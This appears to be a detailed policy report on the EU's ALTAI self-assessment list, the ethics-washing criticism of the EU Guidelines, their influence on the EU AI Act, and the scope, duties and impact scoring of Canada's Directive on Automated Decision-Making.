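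Nobody checks the answers. Only the user can see the results, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, and the group does not guarantee that a system with good scores meets the requirements. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that no certification scheme existed for companies to show that they followed the List. Confidentiality may encourage frank answers, because a team can admit a fault without making it public. It also means that nobody knows how many organisations have completed the List, or what they did next. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, produces a score with consequences, and departments have to publish the results.

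### What users found

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes the most detailed published use of the list. The list was applied to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in the way. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network examines a camera image, and the car brakes if the network finds a pedestrian. A separate safety mechanism rejects images that differ too much from the training data and returns control to the driver. Two members of the research team drafted answers on behalf of an invented supplier, two others revised them with ethics in mind, and four from industry reviewed the result.

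They found most of the List applicable but set aside 18 of the 69 main questions, about a quarter. Some exclusions were straightforward, since drivers do not converse with a braking system and so questions about emotional attachment do not apply, and the carmaker rather than the supplier designs the dashboard. The team also excluded all eight questions on society and the environment because a supplier of one component has little influence on either. This is reasonable for one supplier, but if every supplier reasons the same way, those questions may go unanswered.

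Borg and colleagues are less convincing on redress, which they considered inapplicable because the driver remains responsible for the car. That may well be the legal position, but the people most likely to need redress include a pedestrian whom the camera missed and a motorist who ran into a car that braked for no reason. The team regarded unnecessary braking as the main hazard, since a driver can still brake if the system fails to. A team can thus leave out an important question in good faith, and nothing in the tool flags the omission.

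The exercise produced specific design ideas, such as a light to show drivers when the system was working within the conditions it was built for. The questions on detecting unwanted behaviour also revealed that the product's planned early versions could not send data back for analysis, although the internet-connected versions could. Even a connected car would need something like a feedback button to detect unnecessary braking. The team planned to consult groups such as wheelchair users and children's representatives about the training data. The List added little on safety, because Borg and colleagues concluded that certification under existing car industry standards would cover those questions. Because the company was fictional, the exercise is stronger evidence of what a team can think of when it uses the List than of what a company would pay for.

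The Expert Group had promised that its revision after the pilot would avoid duplication, but Borg and colleagues found that most questions on accountability overlapped with those on safety or transparency. They recommended reorganising the List, adapting it to particular industries and writing separate versions for the design, development and operation of a system. They also complained that teams have to give their definition of fairness but the List doesn't suggest any, so the invented supplier had to make up its own.

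Other users have been more satisfied. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* describes pilots in SHAPES, a European health technology project, whose partners called the tool reliable and easy to use. They could judge ease of use themselves, but reliability is harder to judge because one would want two teams to assess the same system separately and arrive at similar scores. The paper also discusses a proposal to collect past assessments and good examples, which would help newcomers recognize a good answer.

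The tool's recommendations can be disappointing. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team with business and technical backgrounds assessed a system for industrial use. It scored very well on privacy and data governance and lower on human agency and societal well-being. The tool generated no recommendations for the two lower-scoring areas, where the team most needed advice. *E-LENS* (2025) repeats an earlier reviewer's criticism that the List lacks practical recommendations for industry and does not account for an organisation's experience in AI ethics, so new and experienced organisations answer the same questions.

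An X-ray study shows how little may be needed to satisfy a requirement. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025), specialists saw a model's diagnosis with an image highlighting the pixels that had influenced it, and rated their trust in both. The researchers judged the interface fully consistent with human agency and oversight because it made clear that AI was in use. But the list's section on that requirement also covers over-reliance, training and the ability to stop the system. The researchers' separate measurement of trust was more informative because it revealed a problem that their reading of the requirement had missed. It combined the accuracy of the diagnoses with the specialists' ratings, and the low results led them to conclude that their method could identify models unfit for use.

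The List shares these weaknesses with other methods of evaluating trustworthy AI. In their review, *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache found that such evaluation depends primarily on self-assessment. Z-Inspection is an alternative in which independent specialists use the Guidelines' framework to examine a system, as they have done in healthcare and environmental monitoring. Developers then no longer assess their own work, but an inspection takes far more time than completing a web form, and the developer still has to agree to it.

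Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist and former member of the Expert Group, later helped write a shorter version, *An Abbreviated Assessment List* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021). The Expert Group has disbanded, but recent papers still use its 2020 text, and medical researchers have been adding what it lacks. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, from 2026, uses the List as a procedure for putting broad principles into clinical practice. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, from the same year, matches the List's requirements with evidence that a hospital team should be able to produce. For human oversight, this includes a control for overruling the system, a display of how uncertain it is, rules for referring doubtful cases to someone else, and training materials. An outsider could ask to see each of these, which makes them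 considerably more useful than a ticked box.

### Red lines and the charge of ethics washing

The best-known critic of the Guidelines, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped to write them as the representative of European universities in the Expert Group. In his op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published as the Guidelines came out, he called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. He objected mainly to what was removed during the negotiations.

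Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term. The final Guidelines contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and he concluded that no non-negotiable ethical principles were left.

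The published text supports Metzinger on the wording and on most of the substance. All four subjects are still there, but the group presents them as examples of "critical concerns", which a developer can take into account and still proceed. On weapons the group went somewhat further, supporting a 2018 European Parliament resolution that called for negotiations on a binding ban and had passed by 566 votes to 47. Metzinger's conclusion is too strong in one respect, since the passage on trade-offs excludes human dignity from any balancing. But that exclusion is abstract, and a developer of facial recognition can more easily argue that a product respects dignity than that it would fall outside a ban on facial recognition.

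The complaint about membership is easier to check. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations, the total was 26, half the group. Only four members were specialists in ethics, while ten organisations represented consumers or defended civil rights. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry dominated the group too much. She pointed out that SAP was in effect represented three times, through an employee, the chairman and the lobbying association Digitaleurope, while no academic specialist in data protection was a member.

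When a group wants an agreed text, far fewer than half its members can keep a word out of it, even though half would not be enough to outvote the rest. Pachl named the head of Digitaleurope, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, as a leading opponent of the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, so the public account of the negotiations comes largely from the side that lost. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) endorsed Metzinger's criticism, but he was hardly a neutral witness because he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

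Academics, as well as industry, pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control. Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. Metzinger conceded that such scenarios were very unlikely but thought that the group should not ignore them. The final text keeps a brief call to review long-term concerns and moves artificial consciousness and superintelligence to a footnote, which mentions that many consider them unrealistic. The charge of ethics washing does not explain this cut, which came from a disagreement among experts about what deserved attention.

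Metzinger argued that ethics washing was meant to delay or prevent legislation. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Wagner makes a similar argument about technology policy in general and adds the term "ethics-shopping" for the practice of choosing whichever ethical framework suits an organisation. Others focused on enforcement. Rességuier and Rodrigues titled their 2020 paper *AI Ethics Should Not Remain Toothless!* Pachl called voluntary guidelines "far too little" and wanted to discuss product safety, liability and consumers' rights instead.

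Defenders of the Guidelines replied that nobody had intended them to replace law. Smuha, who coordinated the Expert Group, described them in 2019 as part of "a continuous journey" towards an appropriate governance framework. The European Commission reported that stakeholders had welcomed how practical the Guidelines were. Klöver and Fanta, whose article is otherwise critical, found them remarkably concrete compared with earlier codes, which had mostly repeated words such as transparency and responsibility.

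Later events mostly support the defenders on the question of law, since the Guidelines did not prevent legislation, even if companies hoped they would. In June 2019 the same Expert Group, with the same industry members, recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that proposed compulsory checks on high-risk AI before it goes on sale. The AI Act later prohibited several practices, including some on Metzinger's list.

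It is less clear whether the Guidelines delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would not be ready in time. This delayed the discussion by some months, and Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, had no reason to object. But a busy committee with a deadline would have done the same without any plan to obstruct. Nobody can establish how soon the Commission would have proposed a law if it had never asked for guidelines.

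Metzinger changed the emphasis of his criticism a year later. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without the group's direct input and had not even sent its members a copy. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". This is somewhat at odds with the earlier complaint, because a Commission that ignored the Expert Group was also ignoring the industry representatives who made up half of it. The two philosophers still thought the compulsory checks were the White Paper's strongest proposal, since they would encourage developers to consider ethics before finishing a product. But they objected that the checks would apply only in high-risk sectors, which could allow harmful products from other sectors onto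 the market.

Metzinger also objected to the idea of trustworthy AI itself. In an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls it "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The Guidelines partly meet this objection by extending trustworthiness to the people and processes around a system. But the problem returns in practice with the Assessment List, because an untrustworthy company can give its own system excellent scores.

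## How the Guidelines fed into the EU AI Act

Ten months after the Expert Group presented the Guidelines, the Commission suggested binding rules on several of the same subjects. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, had wanted such rules from the start. Its *Laying down the law on AI*, from April 2019, supported the aims of the Guidelines but stressed that they could only be a first step. The AI Act that eventually followed mentions the Guidelines by name, so it is the obvious example for anyone who argues that soft instruments prepare binding law.

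### From the White Paper to the adopted text

The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that the Commission had welcomed the seven requirements of the Guidelines, but it proposes new duties only for high-risk AI. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes white paper on AI* lists the subjects of these duties: training data, record-keeping, information about the system, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The first five have clear counterparts in the Guidelines. Nothing on the list concerned the environment or society at large, so the Commission had begun to narrow the seven requirements more than a year before it drafted a law.

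The Commission also had to decide who should owe each duty, which the Guidelines covered only in general terms. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the Commission planned to assign each duty to whoever was "best placed to address risks". It also wanted people affected by a system to be able to seek human review.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. According to European Sources Online, they reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the final text was published on 12 July 2024. During the negotiations, the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

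The Act sorts AI by risk. It prohibits some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for certain others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. The Guidelines covered all AI, so in 2019 a company with a film recommender should in principle have considered all seven requirements, but the Act makes almost none of them mandatory for that system.

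The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) refers to the Guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recitals can guide a court's interpretation but create no duties. Under recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take into account the Guidelines and a European declaration on digital rights. Recital 27 summarises the Guidelines' seven requirements, describes them as non-binding and states that developers should apply them "when possible".

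The legislators also renamed the Expert Group's seven "requirements" as "principles" in recital 27, presumably because the Act uses "requirements" for legal obligations. The group had derived the seven from four "principles" of its own, and had used the stronger word although its Guidelines were not binding.

### What became of the seven requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain most of the legal requirements for high-risk systems, and Mishcon de Reya's *Section 2* lists their titles. The table draws on the European Commission's consolidated texts of *Article 9*, *Article 10*, *Article 14* and *Article 15*. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system.

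| Requirement in the Guidelines | Binding duties for high-risk systems | What the legislators narrowed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14). | There is no general duty to support people's autonomy, though the Act bans harmful manipulation. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Providers must manage risks, test the system and make it accurate and secure (Articles 9 and 15). | Very little. |
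| Privacy and data governance | Training and test data must meet quality criteria (Article 10). | Privacy remains mainly a matter for data protection law. |
| Transparency | Providers must document the system, enable it to keep records and inform deployers (Articles 11 to 13). | These articles do little to inform the people affected, who have to rely on other provisions. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must look for certain biases and use representative data (Article 10). | Diverse teams and the involvement of stakeholders are voluntary. |
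| Societal and environmental well-being | None of Articles 9 to 15 covers it as a separate subject. | Nearly all of it is voluntary. |
| Accountability | Documentation and records allow authorities to check the system (Articles 11 and 12). | Compensation depends on other laws. |

Of the Guidelines' requirements, technical robustness carried over best into the Act, and it became more exact. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, a figure companies rarely volunteered in their reports under the Hiroshima process. Article 9 requires them to test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. A company that sells exam-scoring software might decide that at most 2 per cent of its marks may differ from an experienced examiner's by more than one grade. It then cannot quietly raise the limit to 5 per cent when the results disappoint. But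 the company still chooses the figure, and the Act requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying by whom.

The Guidelines warn against unfair bias in general, but the legislators wrote a narrower requirement into the AI Act. Under Article 10, providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. A recruitment tool that prefers long cover letters may be unfair to people who write short ones, but it probably doesn't breach Article 10 unless the preference disadvantages a protected group.

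The legislators settled one conflict, between fairness and privacy, that the Guidelines had left to developers. To find out whether software disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company usually needs to know who belongs to it, and data protection law guards this information particularly strictly. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. An amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended this permission to deployers of these systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. Each company still has to show that using the data is strictly necessary in its own case.

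Societal and environmental well-being stayed almost entirely voluntary. Under *Article 95*, the Commission and the member states must help organisations draw up codes of conduct, which may cover energy efficiency, inclusive design, the protection of vulnerable people and elements of the EU's ethical guidelines. These codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress, which is more than the Assessment List requires, but nobody has to write or sign one. The Commission must also ask for technical standards on the energy and resources that AI consumes. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the companies' own obligations in this area "meager".

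Article 95 also encourages codes of conduct under which companies would apply the high-risk requirements to other systems. Human oversight of the film recommender therefore remains voluntary, as it was under the 2019 Guidelines.

### Human oversight when a fine depends on it

*Human agency and oversight*, from the European research project PANELFIT, quotes the Guidelines' passage on this requirement. The passage begins by stating that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making", and adds that they should "allow for human oversight". This wording places both duties on the AI system, which cannot be fined.

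Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

The Guidelines distinguish a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. The legislators dropped these terms and described what the overseers must be able to do instead:

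1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Much of this resembles the Assessment List, which has questions on training, over-reliance and aborting an operation safely, but the Act requires more proof. The exam-scoring company could answer the List's question on over-reliance with a line in the manual. Under the Act, the provider needs technical documentation and instructions that explain the oversight measures, and an authority can ask for evidence that those measures work. If examiners had accepted all of the software's last 40,000 marks, the authority would probably ask whether they had time to read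 the scripts.

Even so, much is still open to argument. The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch. An examiner who is fully aware of automation bias can still accept a wrong mark when tired. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a paper on public services, criticised the 2021 draft for putting little emphasis on the overseers' responsibilities. The final Act has more on the subject, mostly in the deployer's duties. Authorities and courts will have to clarify the rest case by case.

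The most exact rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, and an inspector can easily check that number. But the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

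Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and whether the company cooperated.

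Each member state decides whether and how heavily its authorities can fine public bodies. This is a significant gap because police forces, schools and benefit offices deploy many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. A benefit office that ignored its oversight duties might pay nothing in one country and a substantial fine in another.

### The missing standards

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify what this means for exam marks. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to help. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it has met the duties the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another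 way.

The EU thus relies on voluntary documents to specify what a binding law requires. The Guidelines could also have some influence on these documents, because in recital 27 the legislators encourage standards bodies to take the seven requirements into account.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. SDIA considers this request rushed, since the legislators had not yet finished the Act. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

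The EU responded by postponing the duties. Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply. The legislators explain in the recitals that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, education or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that this gives the standards bodies time to finish their work.

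The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, so a company can comply even if its staff learn little. The legislators reasoned, as a supporter of soft governance might, that such knowledge should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

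Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a delay leaves most of those requirements in place. For a similar reason, the National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027, and companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare.

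### What applies in December 2026

Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including bans on social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. The Omnibus added a ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Under *Article 113*, it took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that breaches any of the nine can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its turnover.

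Transparency duties, including those for AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August 2026. Some providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with one of these duties.

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. Those with the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks these models pose. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, it can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the stronger powers for cases in which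 talking is not enough.

Most of the providers concerned have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act. Following the code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies, but the Commission must take a provider's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The Guidelines never had comparable legal weight.

More than seven years after the Guidelines appeared, the provisions that most resemble them, Articles 9 to 15, still don't apply to anyone. The Guidelines had less influence on the provisions that already apply. The prohibitions are closer to the red lines that the Expert Group removed from its text, and the rules on general-purpose models address a concern that only became major later.

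### Did the Guidelines shape the law?

The documents show that the legislators knew the Guidelines and wanted readers to know it. The Commission welcomed the seven requirements before it proposed any duties, its list in the White Paper overlaps heavily with them, and the final Act cites the Guidelines in its recitals. But the citation is weak evidence that the drafters used the Guidelines, because the Commission had appointed the Expert Group itself, and mentioning the group's work makes a law look well prepared either way.

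A binding duty that appears in the Guidelines but has no precedent in earlier EU law would be better evidence. The most likely candidates are environmental well-being, diverse development teams and stakeholder participation, since ordinary product law required little of the kind from software companies. All three ended up in Article 95 as subjects for voluntary codes, so the Guidelines had the least effect on the Act where existing law supported them least.

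The duties that became binding often resemble older ones in product-safety law. Manufacturers of machines and medical devices were assessing risks, keeping technical files and writing instructions long before 2019. According to recital 9, the AI rules should be consistent with the EU's general framework for marketing products, which dates from 2008. Providers, harmonised standards and market surveillance are part of that framework, and the Guidelines contain no such system. Even without the Expert Group, a Commission that had decided to regulate AI as a product would probably have required something like Articles 9, 11 and 15.

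The General Data Protection Regulation is another possible source. It already restricted decisions made solely by software and gave people a right to human intervention in many of the cases it allowed, and it may well have inspired the White Paper's proposal on human review. But it explains Article 14 only in part, because that article also covers software that merely advises a human. People may follow such advice without thinking, a risk that is prominent in the Expert Group's work. Although stop buttons in factories are much older than AI ethics codes, human oversight is therefore the best candidate for a duty that the Guidelines helped to shape.

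Political pressure explains the decision to legislate better than it explains the law's content. Some member states were considering their own rules, and the legislators feared that different national laws would divide the EU's market. In October 2020 the member states' leaders called for Europe to lead in trustworthy AI, and later that month Parliament passed a resolution asking for a law on the ethical aspects of AI. This pressure wasn't entirely independent of the Guidelines, which had been in circulation for eighteen months and may have influenced what Parliament asked for.

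The Guidelines and the Act may agree partly because both reflect what the Commission wanted from the beginning. The Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018, set up the Expert Group two months later and then drafted the Act.

The Guidelines probably influenced which subjects the Act covers and how it describes them, especially for human oversight. They had much less influence on the decision to legislate or the means of enforcement. The Commission's drafters could start from a list of subjects that more than 350 stakeholders had tried out. But the list did not settle who owes each duty, which systems it covers or what counts as proof. Legislators took three years to answer the first two questions, and the standards bodies are still working on the third.

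Non-binding principles do not reliably lead to binding law. Canada endorsed the OECD Principles in 2019, but its AI bill never passed.

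## Canada's Directive: duties, scores and impact levels

The failure of Canada's AI bill did not affect the Directive, because it never needed Parliament's approval. The Treasury Board issues the Directive under the Financial Administration Act, the law on how the federal government manages its money, staff and property. Macdonald (2025), in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service*, calls it a "mandatory policy instrument". The Directive is a management rule and gives the public no new legal rights.

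The Directive is easy to change because the Treasury Board can amend it, including to relax its requirements, without a vote in Parliament. The Board's secretariat began four reviews of the Directive between 2020 and 2024.

The Directive's legal form matters most to the people whom the decisions affect. If a department uses software to help decide farmers' claims for drought relief, a farmer cannot sue just because the department skipped its Impact Assessment. The farmer can still ask a court to review a refusal under ordinary administrative law, which requires a fair procedure, with stronger protections for more important decisions. A missing notice or explanation might help to show that the procedure was unfair. But the court would be enforcing the right to a fair procedure, which farmers had long before 2019, rather than the Directive.

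### Which systems it covers

The Government of Canada's guide to the Directive's scope lists five conditions a system must meet for the Directive to apply. A covered department must use the system, which must date from after 1 April 2020. The system must also contribute to an administrative decision, replace or assist human judgment, and be in production, meaning it affects real people.

Administrative decisions, which affect people's rights or interests, include approving a drug for sale, opening an investigation into a person's conduct and appointing someone to a government job. They can concern businesses, foreigners abroad or federal employees. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the Directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and security screening.

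The Directive covers partial automation, so it applies even if an officer signs every decision. In the drought relief programme, it would apply if software estimated the probability of fraud, recommended an amount, or only summarised the farmer's file for the officer who decides. Departments could easily overlook summaries because shortening a file does not seem like making a decision. A summary can still affect the decision, since the officer may never see what the language model left out.

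The software does not have to involve AI either. If experienced officers think that first claims above $50,000 deserve a closer look, and a programmer turns their view into a rule, the Directive covers the program. It also covers a program that translates a vague legal criterion such as "serious loss" into a 40 per cent fall in income. But if the regulations limit relief to farms of at least 20 hectares, the Directive does not cover a program that checks the area, because comparing two numbers takes no judgment. Nor does it cover a spreadsheet that only adds up published rates, however large the total.

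The Directive exempts experiments on sample data, but it applies to pilots whose results contribute to decisions about real claims. For example, it would cover a year-long trial that helped decide a few hundred farmers' claims, even if the department called it research.

The Directive has significant exclusions. The Canada Revenue Agency is excluded because of its founding statute, so the Treasury Board cannot bring it in by rewriting the Directive. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by Button, a company that builds software for governments, calls the agency one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making. The Directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are formally exempt, although the government asks departments to follow as much of the Directive as they can without endangering security.

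Systems from before April 2020 are exempt from the Directive until a department significantly modifies them. Adding better analytical capabilities, serving a new group of clients or using the system for another service counts as significant. Security patches, a move to cloud hosting and routine maintenance do not, nor does retraining a model on new data if this does not significantly affect what it can do. A fraud model from 2018 could stay exempt through several rounds of retraining, even if each round changed which farmers it flagged. The exemption gives departments a small incentive to keep old software instead of improving it.

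### The duties in order

The Impact Assessment comes first because its result determines how strict many of the other duties are. A team should complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it can check its answers against the system it built. The department must publish the final version before the system goes into use, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

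From level II upwards, the 2023 text of the Directive also requires a department to give notice in plain language that software will make or help to make the decision. The notice must appear in every channel the department uses, so someone who applies by post should find out as easily as someone who applies online.

The explanation a department must give after a decision depends on the system's impact level. At level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must also give a meaningful explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service, or takes regulatory action against. This leaves out some people whom software harms in other ways. If the system puts a farmer's claim in the slow queue and an officer approves it five months later, the farmer has lost a season but was not refused, so the department arguably does not owe the farmer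 an individual explanation.

Before launch, the department must develop processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias, but the Directive does not require any particular result. The AI Act at least makes providers of high-risk systems test against thresholds they set beforehand. If a Canadian department found that its software refused claims from Indigenous farmers twice as often as claims from others, it would have to consider human rights law, but it would not have exceeded any limit in the Directive.

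After launch, the department has to check outcomes on a schedule, both for unintended results and for compliance with the law. Regular checks matter because a system's results can get worse even if nobody changes it, for example when a model trained on data from ordinary dry summers has to assess claims from an extreme one.

Systems at level II and above need peer review, by at least one qualified expert at levels II and III and at least two at level IV. The experts may come from a university, a research organisation, certain government bodies or a company that the department pays. Under the 2023 text, the department may instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, so a reader can in principle compare the criticism with the finished system. But the department chooses the reviewers,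 and the duty does not require it to take their advice.

At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision and intervene at specific points in the process. Approval to operate also becomes stricter at higher levels. Under the 2023 text, the department's deputy head approves a level III system and the Treasury Board approves a level IV system.

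In the 2023 text, the duty to provide any available recourse does not create a new appeal. For example, if farmers could already ask a second officer to review a refusal, they must still be able to do so. But if no such procedure existed, the Directive does not clearly require one.

Finally, the department must publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives. A report that the system cut the average wait from twelve weeks to three would seem to satisfy this duty, even if it omitted how many refusals officers later reversed.

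Beyond these ten duties, the department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, assess security risks, and keep the right to inspect proprietary software, which affects the terms it must agree with suppliers. For systems at level II or above, it must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different genders, ages, ethnic backgrounds and abilities.

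The table lists the duties that vary by impact level in the 2023 text. The last column gives the changes proposed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from November 2024, before the latest amendments.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Change proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
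| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every channel | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As level III | Notice at level I too |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation with a refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II | Individual explanations also cover how officers used the output |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts | Reviewers also examine the Impact Assessment; no journal option |
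| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required | Analysts cite data where possible and identify gaps |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Training at every level |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision | Humans can override the system at every level |
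| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board | Assistant Deputy Minister approves levels I and II |

The largest change for the people affected comes between levels II and III, because from level III a human must make the final decision. The requirements at level I are unusually light. Under the 2023 text, a person could receive a decision from a level I system without being told that software was used. Bias testing, monitoring, recourse and public reporting apply at every level.

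### How the questionnaire produces a level

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and questions about the effects of the decision for up to 52. The remaining points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

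The score as a percentage of 169 gives the impact level:

- Level I, little to no impact: 0 to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent

The 2023 text also describes the levels in words. Effects at level I are often brief and reversible, while those at level IV are often irreversible and perpetual. A system's score can place it at a different level from the one that describes its effects, because the questionnaire adds up very different things. A system with the maximum for both its effects and its type of decision, and no other points, would have 60 points, or 35.5 per cent, which would put it at level II. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but a fairly simple program that uses little data could decide something irreversible and still stay below level III. A system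 whose decisions are easy to correct can also gain many points for sensitive data.

It makes sense to count data and technology in the score, because personal data from many sources and algorithms that nobody can explain make errors more likely and harder to find. But losing a home does a person the same harm whether the decision came from a simple formula or a neural network.

The tool scores mitigation separately, out of 77 points. Consultation is worth up to 10, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are worth up to 67. The tool deducts 15 per cent from a project's raw impact score if its mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of the maximum, and nothing otherwise.

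Suppose the drought relief system has a raw score of 96. Dividing 96 by 169 gives 56.8 per cent, so the system is at level III, and an officer must make the final decision on every claim. If the department has earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5 per cent, the tool reduces the raw score by 15 per cent, to 81.6. That is 48.3 per cent of 169, so the system is at level II and may refuse a claim without an officer's involvement.

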